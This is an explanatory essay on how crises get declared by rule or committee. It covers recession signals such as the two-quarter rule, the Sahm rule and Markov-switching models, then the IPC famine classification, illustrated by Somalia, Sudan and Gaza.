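Britain has no official dating committee, so politicians and journalists there use the two-quarter rule. In April 2012, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) reported that GDP had fallen in the first quarter after falling at the end of 2011, which counted as a recession under the rule. It was called a "double dip" because it came so soon after the financial crisis, and the opposition blamed the government for it.

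Revisions gradually erased the second fall. The first estimate was a drop of 0.2% in the quarter (British figures are not annualised). The ONS later revised this to a drop of 0.1%, or 0.083% before rounding, according to Conway in *Britain's double dip recession close to being revised away*. In June 2013 it revised the figure to zero, which it described as "removing the phenomenon of two consecutive quarters of negative growth", as Russell (2013) reported in *There was no double-dip recession, says ONS*. By 2018 the estimate for the same quarter was growth of 0.6%. Conway notes that early figures also showed a double dip in the early 1990s, which the ONS revised away in 1998.

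Joe Grice, the ONS's chief economist, played down the change, saying in BBC's *UK double-dip recession revised away* that relatively small quarterly movements "don't affect the overall story". He was right about the economy, but a revision of a tenth of a percentage point had removed a recession. The same release revised the 2008 recession's peak-to-trough fall in GDP from 6.3% to 7.2%, and that much larger revision did not change the number of recessions.

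The mistaken figures did, however, affect official forecasts. In December 2012, when the data showed three consecutive quarters of contraction, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the government's independent forecaster, produced a more pessimistic forecast than before. The OBR (2018) explained that its November 2011 forecast had seemed too optimistic at the time, but that later revisions reversed that conclusion. The first ONS data suggested no growth in 2012, but by 2018 the ONS had revised growth for 2012 to 1.4%.

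### The Sahm rule and the false alarm of 2024

Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, designed her rule in 2019 to trigger automatic government payments to people at the start of a recession. The signal had to come early enough for the payments to help, so she used the unemployment rate, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics normally publishes within about a week of the month's end and hardly revises.

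The rule smooths the rate by averaging three months, then compares the result with its recent low:

Sahm reading = current three-month average − lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months

A Sahm reading of 0.5 percentage points or more signals a recession. Judged on revised data, the rule had signalled every American recession since 1970 without a false alarm. It could also signal a recession sooner than the committee. On 8 May 2020 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported unemployment of 14.7% for April, which put the reading at 4.0, a month before the committee announced the February peak. In July 2022, when the GDP rule was about to signal a recession, the Sahm reading was zero.

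Two years later, the Sahm rule was the one that gave a questionable signal. The unemployment rates first published for May, June and July 2024 were 4.0%, 4.1% and 4.3%, an average of 4.13%. The lowest three-month average in the previous year was 3.60%, from May to July 2023, when the rates were 3.7%, 3.6% and 3.5%. The difference was 0.53 percentage points, so the rule signalled a recession on 2 August 2024. The reading rose to 0.57 in August, fell to exactly 0.50 in September and dropped to 0.43 in October. The September reading met the threshold in descriptions of the rule that require "at least" half a point, but not in those that require "more than" half a point.

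No recession followed. According to the BEA's 2025 figures, GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the second quarter of 2024 and 3.3% in the third. When the signal came, Sahm said she did not think the country was in recession, although she was worried about where the labour market was heading. She thought unusual changes in the supply of workers, including a surge in immigration and the aftermath of the pandemic, were making the rise in unemployment look worse than it was.

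Suppose, for example, that 964 people in a workforce of 1,000 have jobs and 36 are looking for work, so unemployment is 3.6%. Ten newcomers then join the workforce, and four find jobs while six are still looking. Unemployment is now 42 out of 1,010, or about 4.16%. If the rate stayed there, the Sahm reading would approach 0.56, even though nobody had lost a job and employment had risen. The rule is based on the assumption that unemployment rises because employers are cutting back, as it usually had in the recessions Sahm studied.

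The same weakness can hide a recession. If ten workers among the original 1,000 people lose their jobs while ten of the unemployed leave the country or give up looking for work, the number of unemployed is still 36, now out of 990, so the unemployment rate barely moves. But employment has fallen by about 1%, close to the average fall in the six recessions that the NBER committee used as its benchmark in 2001.

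A low reading is therefore only moderately reassuring. EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no signals as of Dec. 3* (2026) gives the latest reading as 0.00, with unemployment at 4.1%. New claims for unemployment benefits averaged 194,000 a week, their lowest level in a year. The claims are useful extra evidence because a wave of layoffs should push them up even if the workforce is shrinking.

The right threshold also depends on the country. The Reserve Bank of Australia prefers a version that requires a rise of 0.75 points, which produces fewer false alarms but later signals. Econbrowser's *Sahm Rule* (2026) applied it after a surprise jump in Australian unemployment in November 2026 and found that the reading had not reached the threshold. The calculation used the latest revised unemployment figures, so it only approximates what an observer would have seen in real time. Sahm told the Australian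 broadcaster ABC that Australia could reach the threshold within six to 12 months.

### Markov-switching models

A statistical model can give a probability of recession instead of a yes or no. *How Economists Define and Determine Recessions* (Wall, 2022) traces the idea that an economy has separate phases of expansion and recession to Burns and Mitchell's 1946 book. In 1989 the economist James Hamilton turned this idea into a model that a computer could estimate, known as a Markov-switching model. The Romers used a model of this kind in their exercise with postwar GDP.

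The model assumes that the economy is always in one of two states, which nobody can observe directly. In one state GDP tends to grow, and in the other it tends to shrink. Growth varies around its average in both states, so GDP can shrink for a quarter even when the economy is in the growth state. Each quarter, the economy has some chance of switching states. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this chance depends only on the current state and not on how long it has lasted. A computer searches for the averages and switching chances that make the observed history of GDP most likely, without using the NBER's recession dates.

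Once it has those values, the model updates its probability of recession every quarter in two steps. In the Romers' estimates, for example, GDP grew at 3.9% a year in the good state and shrank at 1.6% in the bad one. Their figures for how often and how long the economy shrank imply roughly a 5% chance of entering a recession in any quarter and a 30% chance of leaving one. Suppose that growth in each state follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of three percentage points (a round figure chosen for the example), and that the probability of recession was 5% at the end of 2021.

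The first step allows for a switch between expansion and recession. The chance of recession in the next quarter is 0.05 × 0.70 (a recession continues) plus 0.95 × 0.05 (a recession begins), or about 8%.

The second step brings in the new GDP figure, using Bayes' rule:

P(recession given growth) = p × R / (p × R + (1 − p) × E)

Here p is the 8% from the first step, R measures how likely the observed growth is in a recession, and E measures how likely it is in an expansion. In the July 2022 figures, GDP fell at a rate of 1.6% in the first quarter. That is about 5.4 times as likely in a recession as in an expansion, so the probability of recession rises to 33%. After the second quarter's fall of 0.9%, the same two steps raise it to 55%.

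With the 2025 figures for the same quarters, −1.0% and +0.6%, the model gives recession probabilities of 25% and then 27%. The revision changes the probability substantially, but it does not require retracting a declared recession. The model also accounts for the depth of a decline, which the two-quarter rule does not. A single quarter of GDP falling at a 5% rate would have raised the probability from 5% to 79%.

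Someone still has to choose a threshold for declaring a recession. Hamilton publishes a GDP-based index that signals a recession when the probability of one rises above 67%, and signals its end only when the probability falls below 33%. The gap stops the index from flipping back and forth when the evidence is mixed. Hamilton waits for one more quarter of GDP data before calculating the figure for any quarter, because the extra data help distinguish a blip from a turning point. He never revises the figure afterwards. The index stayed below 67% in 2022.

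This caution delays detection. Hamilton's figure for a quarter comes out about four months after the quarter ends, so even a sharp recession that began on the first day of a quarter would take about seven months to detect, the same as under the two-quarter rule.

In a 2008 paper, Marcelle Chauvet and Jeremy Piger tried to do better with monthly data. Their model estimates the common movement in four of the series that the NBER committee watches (payroll employment, income less transfers, industrial production and sales) and applies the two-state idea to it. They called a recession once its probability had been above 80% for three months in a row, and called its end once the probability had been below 20% for three months. To make the test fair, they used only the figures available at each date, before later revisions.

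Over about 30 years of data, the model came close to reproducing the committee's dates, and matched them better than a simpler procedure that looks for high and low points in the series. It would have identified troughs considerably sooner than the committee did, but it had no such advantage at peaks. The three-month requirement probably explains much of why it wasn't faster at peaks. The sales figures come out about two months late, so the model needs around five months to call a peak even if the probability jumps immediately, and longer if it climbs slowly. The committee is easier to beat on speed at troughs because the model doesn't have to settle whether a new downturn would count as a separate recession.

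The result is encouraging, but it covers only four recessions. The paper also judged the model by how well it matched the committee. A close match shows that a computer can largely reproduce the committee's judgment, but not whether that judgment was right.

A model's results also depend on the past data used to estimate it, and this is harder to see than a threshold of 0.5. In the example above, GDP growth of 1% counts as slight evidence of recession because it is nearer to −1.6% than to 3.9%, but in an economy where growth is normally slow, such as Japan's, 1% is ordinary. American GDP fell at an annual rate of 17.4% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. If modellers re-estimate a two-state model with those quarters included, the "recession" state may come to mean a collapse on that scale, and a normal recession may then look like a weak expansion. Modellers therefore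 have to decide how to treat 2020, and most readers of the resulting index will not know what they chose.

### The euro area's committee

The Centre for Economic Policy Research, a European network of economists, set up a dating committee for the euro area in 2002. The committee defines a recession much as the NBER does, but adds that the decline is usually visible in two or more consecutive quarters of falling GDP, employment and other measures. It therefore treats the two-quarter pattern as a typical sign of a recession rather than a conclusive test.

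The euro area's committee dates recessions by quarter, whereas the NBER's main chronology goes by month. It also requires similar economic developments in most member countries, a criterion the NBER doesn't need, so a slump in one large economy should not be enough to put the whole area in recession.

The committee's slowest decision concerned the recession that began after the third quarter of 2011, during the area's debt crisis. Growth returned in 2013, but it was so weak that in June 2014 the committee was still unwilling to say the recession had ended, and suggested the area might only be in a long pause in the recession. In October 2015 it placed the trough in the first quarter of 2013, two and a half years earlier. The two-quarter rule would have ended the recession as soon as GDP rose, though the committee's hesitation might have seemed more sensible to unemployed people in Spain or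 Greece.

### When money depends on the signal

Sahm made the strongest case for a formula in 2019. Her plan would have paid out about 0.7% of GDP in its first year, starting when the reading reached 0.5. The NBER committee's announcements come too late to trigger such payments. A formula written into law also protects the payments from a government that would rather not admit to a recession.

If the plan had been law in August 2024, though, it would have sent out roughly $200 billion while the economy was growing at more than 3% a year. That is an expensive false alarm, but perhaps a tolerable one if it happens once in 50 years and the payments shorten several real recessions. A more awkward problem is that the rule's own author could see what was wrong with the signal when it appeared, but the payments would have gone out regardless of what she knew.

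One repair would be to require falling payroll employment as well. That would have stopped the 2024 payments, since the first figures for July showed 114,000 new jobs. But payroll figures are revised much more than the unemployment rate, so the repaired rule would be less stable than the original. Designers who add a condition after every mistake will end up with a rule that, like the Japanese classifiers, fits the past perfectly, but they won't know whether it will work next time.

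Another option is to let the formula trigger a payment unless a small panel blocks it within a few weeks and publishes its reasons. This keeps most of the speed because payment is the default. It also brings back discretion, so a government could pressure the panel, but the public would at least know the reading, the threshold and who had blocked the payment.

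## How the IPC classifies famine, and what Somalia showed about timing

The IPC classifies an area as in famine, the last of its five phases, only if the area meets three fixed numerical thresholds and a panel of independent experts agrees with the result.

The scale began in Somalia in 2004, and a partnership of UN agencies, charities and regional bodies now runs it. The current edition of its rules is the IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021). A recent annex, published in Spanish as the IPC's *Protocolos para la clasificación de crisis alimentarias y nutricionales prolongadas*, replaced the rules for chronic hunger with rules for crises that last for years. The famine thresholds have not changed.

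### Five phases and three tests

Analysts grade households first and then areas. The last column of the table shows how many people in Somalia the IPC (2026) expected to be in each phase between April and June 2026.

| Phase | Name | Typical household | People in Somalia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal | Meets its food and other basic needs | 5.7 million |
| 2 | Stressed | Eats just enough but can't afford some other essentials | 7.7 million |
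| 3 | Crisis | Goes short of food, or avoids it only by selling things it needs to earn a living | 4.2 million |
| 4 | Emergency | Has large gaps in its food, or survives by giving up its last means of earning | 1.9 million |
| 5 | Catastrophe (household) or Famine (area) | Has almost no food and no way left to get any | 0 |

The IPC assigns an area the most severe phase that at least 20% of its people have reached. In Bay, a region of southern Somalia, it expected 23% of people to be in Phase 4 and nobody in Phase 5. If classified as a single area, Bay would therefore be in Phase 4, even though about three-quarters of its people were expected to be in less severe phases.

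For the IPC to classify a famine, at least 20% of households must face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of young children must be acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 must be dying each day. Analysts count only deaths from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease, so they exclude people killed by violence. They can apply these tests to any area or group of at least 10,000 people.

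Meeting one threshold isn't enough for an area to be classified as in famine. In the spring of 2026, 37.1% of young children in Burhakaba, a district of Bay, were acutely malnourished, well above the famine threshold for malnutrition. But the IPC found no households there in Phase 5, so the district was not in famine.

For the other phases, analysts weigh several imperfect indicators together with no fixed formula, a method the IPC calls convergence of evidence. The indicators often contradict each other, and the analysts may not agree. A famine classification leaves less room for interpretation because each test has a numerical threshold, but analysts still have to decide how far to trust the data.

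### Solid evidence, reasonable evidence and a tape measure

The IPC scores each piece of evidence by how sound the method was and how recent the data are. For a full famine classification, analysts normally need reliable, direct evidence on all three tests, plus four pieces of supporting evidence. They may infer the result of the food test from other evidence if they have good direct data on malnutrition and deaths.

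Such data are rarely available in a war, so in 2019 the IPC added a category called "Famine Likely", according to the UN World Food Programme's *New guidelines enhance food insecurity and malnutrition analysis*. The analysts who studied Somalia in 2011 had no such category. An IPC (2025) factsheet now calls it "Famine with reasonable evidence", as distinct from "Famine with solid evidence". It applies when an area has clearly passed two of the three tests and analysts judge from other evidence that it has probably passed the third. The two labels differ in the strength of the evidence, not the severity of the hunger, and the manual calls for immediate large-scale action in both cases.

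Malnutrition is usually the easiest of the three to measure. The standard method compares a child's weight with that of healthy children of the same height, which requires scales, a measuring board and trained staff. The other common method is to measure the child's upper arm with a tape. A health worker can do that in seconds at a clinic or a roadside, but it identifies a somewhat different, and usually smaller, group of children as malnourished, so the famine threshold is 15% by arm measurement and 30% by weight and height. The manual accepts arm measurements for a "Famine Likely" finding if analysts understand how the two measures relate in that area and have other evidence on the causes of malnutrition. World Peace Foundation's *How Many People Have Died of Famine in Gaza?* notes that analysts have used arm measurements to classify famine in South Sudan and Sudan.

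Where aid workers can barely enter an area, the rules allow even rougher methods. Teams may fly in by helicopter for a few hours, count graves, or measure people who have just walked out and adjust for the length of their journey. The IPC accepts such evidence because the places nobody can reach are often the hungriest. If it required better evidence, an army could prevent a famine finding by blocking access.

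### From the working group to the Famine Review Committee

The process starts with a national working group, hosted by the government where feasible, in which officials, UN agencies and charities examine the data and agree on a phase for each area. Consensus doesn't require unanimity, but it takes time, and the manual lists it among the system's limitations.

If the working group thinks an area may be in famine, it asks the IPC's central office, the Global Support Unit, for a famine review, which is required before publication. If the group can't agree, a partner organisation or the support unit can start the review, so a government can't stop it simply by withholding consent. Experts who took no part in the original analysis first check that it followed the rules. The Famine Review Committee, four to six independent specialists in food security and nutrition, then decides whether the classification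 is plausible. The committee can reject a famine finding, or support one based on all the evidence when the data fall short of the usual minimum. The IPC publishes the committee's report.

A famine finding can describe current conditions or project what analysts expect to happen. A "risk of famine" is weaker, because it refers to a worst case that is plausible but not the most likely outcome. The manual has no procedure for determining afterward the month in which a famine began, whereas the NBER committee's main job is to do this for recessions.

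The IPC also does not declare famine itself. It says that it provides the analysis for governments and others to make a declaration, according to *Integrated Food Security Phase Classification*, a summary by the Indian exam-coaching firm Vajiram & Ravi. In 2011 the United Nations declared famine in Somalia using the IPC's criteria. This arrangement is practical because the IPC needs governments to host its working groups and let survey teams in, and it has no money or power of its own to attach to a declaration. In practice, though, aid agencies and newspapers consider the matter settled once the committee issues its finding, so the IPC functions as a declaration body.

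### Why a test that counts deaths comes late

In a population of 100,000, the famine threshold is 20 deaths a day. Few places at risk of famine keep a full register of deaths, so survey teams visit a sample of households and ask who has died, preferably over about the previous 90 days. A survey of 3,000 people over 90 days covers 270,000 person-days. If the true death rate is exactly at the threshold of two per 10,000 a day, the team should expect to hear of 54 deaths.

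The actual count will vary by chance. If deaths are independent of each other, the standard deviation of the count is about its square root, so

95% interval ≈ (54 ± 1.96 × √54) / 270,000

which is roughly 1.5 to 2.5 deaths per 10,000 a day. The real uncertainty is larger. Survey teams save time by visiting clusters of neighbouring households, and neighbours share wells, markets and epidemics, so each extra household adds less information. If clustering doubles the variance, the interval widens to about 1.2 to 2.8. A district with a true rate of 1.6 would then appear to pass the test about one time in eight, and a district exactly at the threshold would fail it about half the time. Halving the interval takes four times as many households.

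If the overall death rate is below two per 10,000 a day but its confidence interval includes two, the manual allows analysts to use the death rate among children under five instead, with a threshold of four per 10,000 a day.

Even a perfect count of deaths would come late, because hungry people lose weight before they die. In *Rethinking current famine classification*, a letter in *The Lancet*, de Zwarte, de Waal and Lumey point out that rations in the occupied western Netherlands fell below 1,500 calories a day in late 1944, three months before deaths began to rise.

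The 90-day recall period adds a further delay. Suppose that a district of 100,000 people normally has five deaths a day, and that after a harvest fails, the daily figure rises by five each month. It reaches 20 after three months, by which time about 675 more people have died than usual. But a 90-day survey also counts earlier weeks, when fewer people were dying, so its average won't reach 20 a day until four and a half months after the harvest fails. By then, 27 or 28 people are dying each day, and about 1,500 more people have died than usual. Fieldwork, analysis and review take further weeks.

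The IPC doesn't hide this. Its manual describes action taken after a famine classification as "de facto, a late response".

### Somalia in 2011

Somalia's 2011 famine followed many warnings. FEWS NET, a famine-monitoring network funded by the US government, warned of drought there in August 2010. It and FSNAU, the UN food-security unit in Somalia, then issued 16 special warnings, according to ReliefWeb's *Study suggests 258,000 Somalis died due to severe food insecurity*. In March 2011 several agencies jointly warned that famine was likely if the April–June rains failed. The United Nations declared famine in parts of the south on 20 July and added more regions over the next two months.

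Nobody published a death toll at the time. The standard estimate comes from Checchi and Robinson (2013), *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia*, commissioned by FSNAU and FEWS NET. They divided southern and central Somalia into 42 groups by region and way of life, and estimated a death rate for each group in each month. They used household surveys where these existed and filled the gaps with a statistical model built from 205 surveys going back to 2007. The model predicted deaths from continuous records of factors such as fighting, epidemics, aid deliveries and the amount of grain a day's wage would buy. They then subtracted a baseline, the deaths they would have expected if food had stayed as affordable as before and malnutrition had not set off epidemics.

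An estimated 258,000 excess deaths occurred between October 2010 and April 2012, with a 95% interval of 244,000 to 273,000. Slightly more than half were children under five. About one in ten of the region's young children died because of the crisis.

That interval is misleadingly narrow because it treats the baseline as known. Checchi and Robinson also estimated the baseline in two other ways, which gave tolls as low as 143,000. They gave reasons for trusting those methods less, but the choice of baseline clearly affects the estimate far more than sampling error does.

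By the same estimates, excess deaths began to build up in October 2010 and exceeded 20,000 a month from May to October 2011. UNHCR's *Somalia famine killed nearly 260,000 people, half of them children*, an archived UN news report, puts the toll at about 30,000 a month from May to August. At that rate, some 80,000 people died between the start of May and the declaration on 20 July, not counting deaths in the seven months before. Several members of the Famine Review Committee and other specialists wrote in The New Humanitarian's *Hunger deaths aren’t simply about famine or no famine* (2021) that nearly half of the hunger-related deaths occurred before an area reached the famine thresholds or outside the areas declared to be in famine.

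The declaration came more than nine months after the first excess deaths, a longer lag than the NBER committee's average for a peak. The lag was probably much shorter from the date when the death rate passed two per 10,000, because surveys before 2011 had stayed below that level and the recorded peak came between July and October. Most of the delay therefore seems to have come from the rule rather than from the people applying it.

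An earlier declaration would not have saved everyone, because armed groups had restricted several relief agencies and fighting kept others out. But donors and agencies had been reading warnings for almost a year, and ENN's *Mortality in Somalia during food insecurity and famine (2010-2012)* notes that excess deaths rose well before relief began to be mobilised.

### Somalia in 2022

A decade later, after several failed rainy seasons in a row, the IPC warned of famine again. During 2022 its reviews found a risk of famine in parts of the south, and it projected that famine would follow, but it never classified one. UN Somalia later said the government and aid agencies had "narrowly averted" famine.

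*From insight to action* (2023), a study led by the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine with UNICEF and WHO, estimated that the drought still caused 43,000 excess deaths in 2022. Its method was similar to the 2013 study's. The researchers combined 238 household surveys with monthly data on conflict, disease, food prices and children treated for severe malnutrition, then compared the estimated death rate with that of an earlier period.

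| | 2010–12 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| IPC finding | Famine, from July 2011 | Famine projected but never classified |
| Area and period studied | Southern and central Somalia, 19 months | Whole country, 12 months |
| Excess deaths | 258,000 | 43,000 |
| Lowest estimate with another baseline | 143,000 | 24,200 |
| Share under five | 52% | About half |

The summary of the 2022 study gives no interval for the estimate of 43,000, only a warning that the intervals are wide. The estimate again depends heavily on the baseline. It is 43,000 when compared with 2015–16 and 24,200 when compared with 2019–21. A later study in the same series, reported in UNICEF's *From insight to action*, estimated 71,100 excess deaths from January 2022 to June 2024.

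Somalia's national death rate in 2022 rose only from 0.33 to 0.38 per 10,000 people a day, less than a fifth of the famine threshold. But a small rise across a whole country can mean more deaths than a famine in one district. The estimated 43,000 deaths in a year average about 118 a day, while a district of 200,000 people exactly at the famine threshold would lose 40 a day, including those who would have died anyway. The study found that most of the drought deaths were among the many people who spent long periods in Phases 3 and 4, and few were in the small pockets of Phase 5.

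A higher count of people in Phase 5 doesn't always mean a famine classification either. A table from the World Peace Foundation (2025) lists 214,000 Somalis in Phase 5 in 2022, when there was no famine, and 80,000 South Sudanese in early 2017, when there was one. The South Sudanese famine was concentrated in two counties, Leer and Mayendit. It lasted about three months and caused roughly 1% of deaths in the first four years of the country's civil war, according to the specialists writing in The New Humanitarian.

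Recession signals are normally judged on whether a recession follows. By that standard, the 2022 projection was a false alarm, since the predicted famine didn't occur. But a famine projection is meant to bring in aid that prevents the famine. The 2022 projection may have been correct about what would have happened without more aid, though nobody can check that directly.

### The warnings of 2026

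Somalia had two more risk-of-famine findings in 2026, and neither ended in famine. On 14 May the IPC reported that Burhakaba would be at risk if the rains failed, food prices soared and less aid arrived than planned. It was the first such warning for Somalia since 2022, according to Reuters' *Parts of Somalia face famine risk for first time since 2022* (2026). WFP's *UN agencies warn of worsening hunger and malnutrition crisis* (2026) reported that the number of Somalis in Phase 4 had tripled in less than a year. Donors had funded only 15% of the year's aid plan, according to the Norwegian Refugee Council's statement *Crisis hunger levels worsen in Somalia* (2026).

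By August malnutrition in Burhakaba had fallen from 37.1% to 22.6%. FSNAU's *A New Risk of Famine Arises* (2026) credits this largely to a targeted increase in health and nutrition aid, along with better food supplies. The same report, issued on 23 September, found a new risk of famine among displaced people in the town of Baidoa. The analysts expected nearly 26,000 of them to be in Phase 5 between October and December, and thought famine was possible if El Niño brought more severe flooding than forecast.

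The floods were milder than the analysts had feared. In late November the IPC withdrew the warning because the worst case had not happened and was unlikely before the end of the year, as allAfrica's *Somalia* (2026) reported. About 5.3 million Somalis were still in Phase 3 or worse. A UN report on hunger hotspots published that month still listed Somalia among the five most worrying countries, according to Al-Shorouk (2026), an Egyptian newspaper.

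The two warnings ended for different reasons. In Burhakaba, aid probably helped, but the season also improved, and there was no similar district without aid for comparison. In Baidoa, the weather turned out better than it might have. Someone who only counted warnings and famines would score both as false alarms and learn little about whether the analysts had judged the risk well.

### Is the famine threshold too high?

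Critics of the threshold argue that the word "famine" matters too much. Donors wait for a famine declaration, and by the time it comes many people have died. People in Phase 4 who never reach Phase 5 get less attention, even when they account for most of the deaths. The specialists in The New Humanitarian, some of whom help decide when the label applies, want governments and donors to look at how many people are in each phase and for how long, rather than only at whether there is a famine.

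The 2008 edition of the manual, published by FAO, the UN's food agency, already addressed this problem. It explained that Phase 3 was meant to draw attention to a stage that might not be the "CNN/BBC moment" of mass starvation.

The main reply is that a strict label keeps its force, because the word "famine" causes alarm by implying an extreme loss of life. If it also covered Phase 4, it would have applied to 1.9 million people in Somalia alone in mid-2026, and officials would soon get used to it. This works only if donors will act on the lower phases without the word, and recent experience is discouraging. In *Real risk of famine in Somalia due to aid cuts* (Ferris, 2025), Nasir Arush, the minister of humanitarian affairs in Somalia's South West State, said that donors normally redirect money when an area reaches Phase 4, but that very little of this was happening. In September 2026, with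 a second famine warning in force, aid agencies still expected food aid to reach less than 0.5% of Somalis by the end of the year. Cuts on that scale would probably have happened under any label.

Lowering the death-rate threshold would lead to earlier famine findings, but also to more false ones. In the made-up district, a survey would show one death per 10,000 people a day after about two and a half months, when some 450 extra people had died, compared with 1,500 at the current threshold. But Checchi and Robinson estimated that southern and central Somalia would have had a rate between 0.5 and 0.8 even without the 2011 crisis. In a district with a steady rate of 0.8, the clustered survey described above would show a rate of 1 or more about 20% of the time. The other two famine tests would catch many of these errors, but not in places where hunger and malnutrition are always high.

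De Zwarte and colleagues object to using one threshold everywhere. They calculate that deaths would have to rise six- or sevenfold to reach two per 10,000 in rural Somalia or South Sudan, but more than twentyfold in a richer, urban population with a low normal death rate, such as Gaza's. In the Netherlands in the winter of 1944–45, the death rate among young children would not have reached the threshold for that group, although mortality among those aged one to four rose sevenfold.

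A fixed threshold does mean different things in different populations. But a threshold based on the increase in deaths would need an agreed baseline, and baselines are the weakest part of the Somali estimates. Changing the baseline cut the estimated death toll by more than 40% in both 2011 and 2022. A famine committee using this kind of threshold could end up arguing over what was normal while the crisis got worse.

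Their other suggestion, to collect earlier signs of hunger, avoids that problem. Dutch women who went hungry in the last three months of pregnancy had babies about 300 grams lighter than those born before the famine. Birthweight responds within weeks, and measuring it requires only a scale. But births have to take place where somebody has one, and by September 2026 funding cuts had closed 380 health facilities in Somalia.

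In a 2026 paper, Paul Howe, who directs the Feinstein International Center at Tufts University, distinguishes the risk of famine, the process leading to it, the famine itself and its legacy, according to the center's *New insights for understanding when famines begin and end*. Under the scheme he proposes, Somalia could have been classified as in a famine process from late 2010, when excess deaths began, and in famine from mid-2011. The word "famine" would keep its strict meaning, and donors would have an earlier date to act on, though they might still not act.

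De Zwarte and colleagues warn that requiring a crisis to meet all three tests before it counts as famine also gives governments a reason to restrict access to data. In South Sudan, the authorities had not allowed countrywide collection of mortality figures. In late 2020, the Famine Review Committee found that famine was likely in Pibor County but lacked the data for a full classification, and the government insisted that there was no famine.

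## Famine findings disputed by governments: Sudan and Gaza

South Sudan's government disputed a famine finding in 2020. Since 2024, the IPC has met stronger resistance from governments in two other wars. Sudan's government stopped cooperating with the IPC the day before a famine report came out. Israel, which controls all access to Gaza, has published long criticisms of the IPC's methods. The IPC still found famine in both Sudan and Gaza, but it left some of the hungriest areas unclassified.

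### Zamzam, 2024

War broke out in April 2023 between Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group. By the summer of 2024 the RSF was besieging the area around El Fasher, the last big city in Darfur that it didn't control. About 500,000 displaced people lived nearby in Zamzam camp, and no aid had reached them for months.

On 1 August 2024 the Famine Review Committee found famine in Sudan's Zamzam camp, as TimesLIVE's *Global food monitor says famine has taken hold in Sudan's Darfur* (2024) reported. According to Middle East Eye's *Sudan*, the committee judged that the camp had met the famine criteria for malnutrition and deaths, and that famine had prevailed there in June and July. The finding came soon after those months, but about half a year after the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières had found serious evidence in a January survey. The charity had recorded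 2.5 deaths per 10,000 people a day in the camp, above the famine threshold, and acute malnutrition in about a quarter of young children, somewhat below the threshold.

Part of the delay was political. Reuters reported later in 2024 that Sudan's government had obstructed the IPC's work and delayed the Zamzam finding for months. The government hosted the national working group but couldn't block the finding altogether, partly because the committee had a second analysis from FEWS NET to review, as Food Security Portal's *Famine Plausible in Parts of Sudan, According to IPC Famine Review Committee* explains.

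The government stood to lose from a famine classification, which UN officials thought could lead the Security Council to authorise aid deliveries across Sudan's borders. Two weeks after the finding, the government reopened the Adré crossing from Chad, which it had closed in February. American-sponsored peace talks were opening in Geneva at the same time, so the reopening can't be attributed to the finding alone.

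### Five areas and a suspension

On 24 December 2024 the IPC published a second set of findings. The committee now found famine in five areas: Zamzam, two other camps near El Fasher, and two communities in the western Nuba Mountains, one of residents and one of displaced people. It projected that famine would spread to five more areas by May 2025.

Sudan's agriculture minister had written to the IPC the day before to suspend the government's participation. He accused the IPC of issuing unreliable reports that undermined Sudan's sovereignty and dignity. He said the analysis lacked up-to-date malnutrition data and ignored the summer harvest, and he doubted that anyone could collect sound data in territory held by the RSF.

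The complaint about old data was partly fair, although the government had helped to cause the shortage of recent data. The other two complaints were weak, because a good national harvest doesn't rule out famine in a camp that food cannot reach, and the three camps near El Fasher were still outside RSF control.

After the suspension, the IPC's global office continued to issue findings without the government. Its Sudan reports, including IPC (2026), now carry a notice that they do not necessarily reflect the views of "stakeholders in Sudan". In November 2025, the IPC announced that two more places, El Fasher and the besieged town of Kadugli, were in famine with reasonable evidence (IPC, 2025).

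That finding described conditions in September. By the time it came out, the RSF had captured El Fasher, ending the siege that had caused the famine. FEWS NET (2025) reported mass killings in the city and said tens of thousands of people had fled.

### Hunger that nobody can classify

In the same report, the IPC estimated that conditions in Dilling, another besieged town, were similar to those in Kadugli, but it had too little data to classify Dilling. FEWS NET thought famine was possible there, based on more limited evidence.

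Even a famine finding with reasonable evidence requires an area to have clearly passed two of the three tests. Analysts can ask about food by telephone, but they usually have to visit to measure children and count deaths. An army that keeps survey teams out can therefore leave them with only the food test and prevent a finding, without showing or even claiming that people are eating.

Four cases since August 2025 show how much evidence of hunger can exist without a famine classification.

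| Place | What analysts knew | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| North Gaza, August 2025 | 28% of households interviewed by phone reported very severe hunger | Enough measurements of children to classify malnutrition |
| Dilling, September 2025 | Conditions probably similar to Kadugli, which was in famine | Enough data for any classification |
| Um Baru and Kernoi, North Darfur, December 2025 | 52.9% and about 34% of children acutely malnourished | A full analysis of all three tests |
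| Two camps in Eastern Jebel Marra, South Darfur, 2026 | 38% and 30.8% of children acutely malnourished, severe hunger and high death rates | Enough surveys for a full analysis |

The figures for Um Baru and Kernoi come from UN News (2026). The IPC published them in an alert on 5 February 2026, after people displaced from El Fasher had moved into the region. An alert draws attention to new evidence between full analyses. It does not classify an area or estimate how many people are in each phase (IPC, 2026). In the North Darfur alert, the IPC called for a new analysis without delay.

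The new analysis, published in May, covered all of Sudan for February to May and put 19.5 million people, 41% of the population, in Phase 3 or worse. Arab48 (2026), an Arabic news site, points out that the analysis covered 195 localities and displacement sites for those months, but only 56, with about 8.3 million people, for the months after, because the analysts did not have the data to project further. A reader comparing the two totals could mistakenly think that hunger in Sudan had fallen by more than half.

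In October 2026 the IPC issued another alert for Darfur and Kordofan, which faced severe drought as well as war. UN News' *Sudan* reports that 13 of the 17 nutrition surveys in Darfur since January had found critical levels of malnutrition. The Famine Review Committee said it had too few surveys for a full analysis, although the evidence it had pointed to a rapid decline. A month later UN food agencies still listed 13 areas of Sudan as at risk of famine, according to The National's *UN warns of worsening hunger in Middle East due to conflict* (2026).

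Some of this data is missing for reasons other than deliberate obstruction. Gunmen fired on two trucks working for the World Food Programme in early October, and less than half of Sudan's aid appeal was funded. Missing data hinders classification whatever the cause, and an army that wants to hide a famine can rely on that.

One remedy would be to presume famine wherever a warring party refuses access and the available evidence looks bad, as a court may draw a conclusion from a party's refusal to hand over documents. Warring parties would no longer benefit from hiding conditions, but the rule would also produce false alarms in places that are dangerous but not in famine, and give governments better grounds for calling the findings unreliable. The IPC says that conditions in an unclassified place are probably as bad as in a neighbouring famine, but does not classify the place as being in famine.

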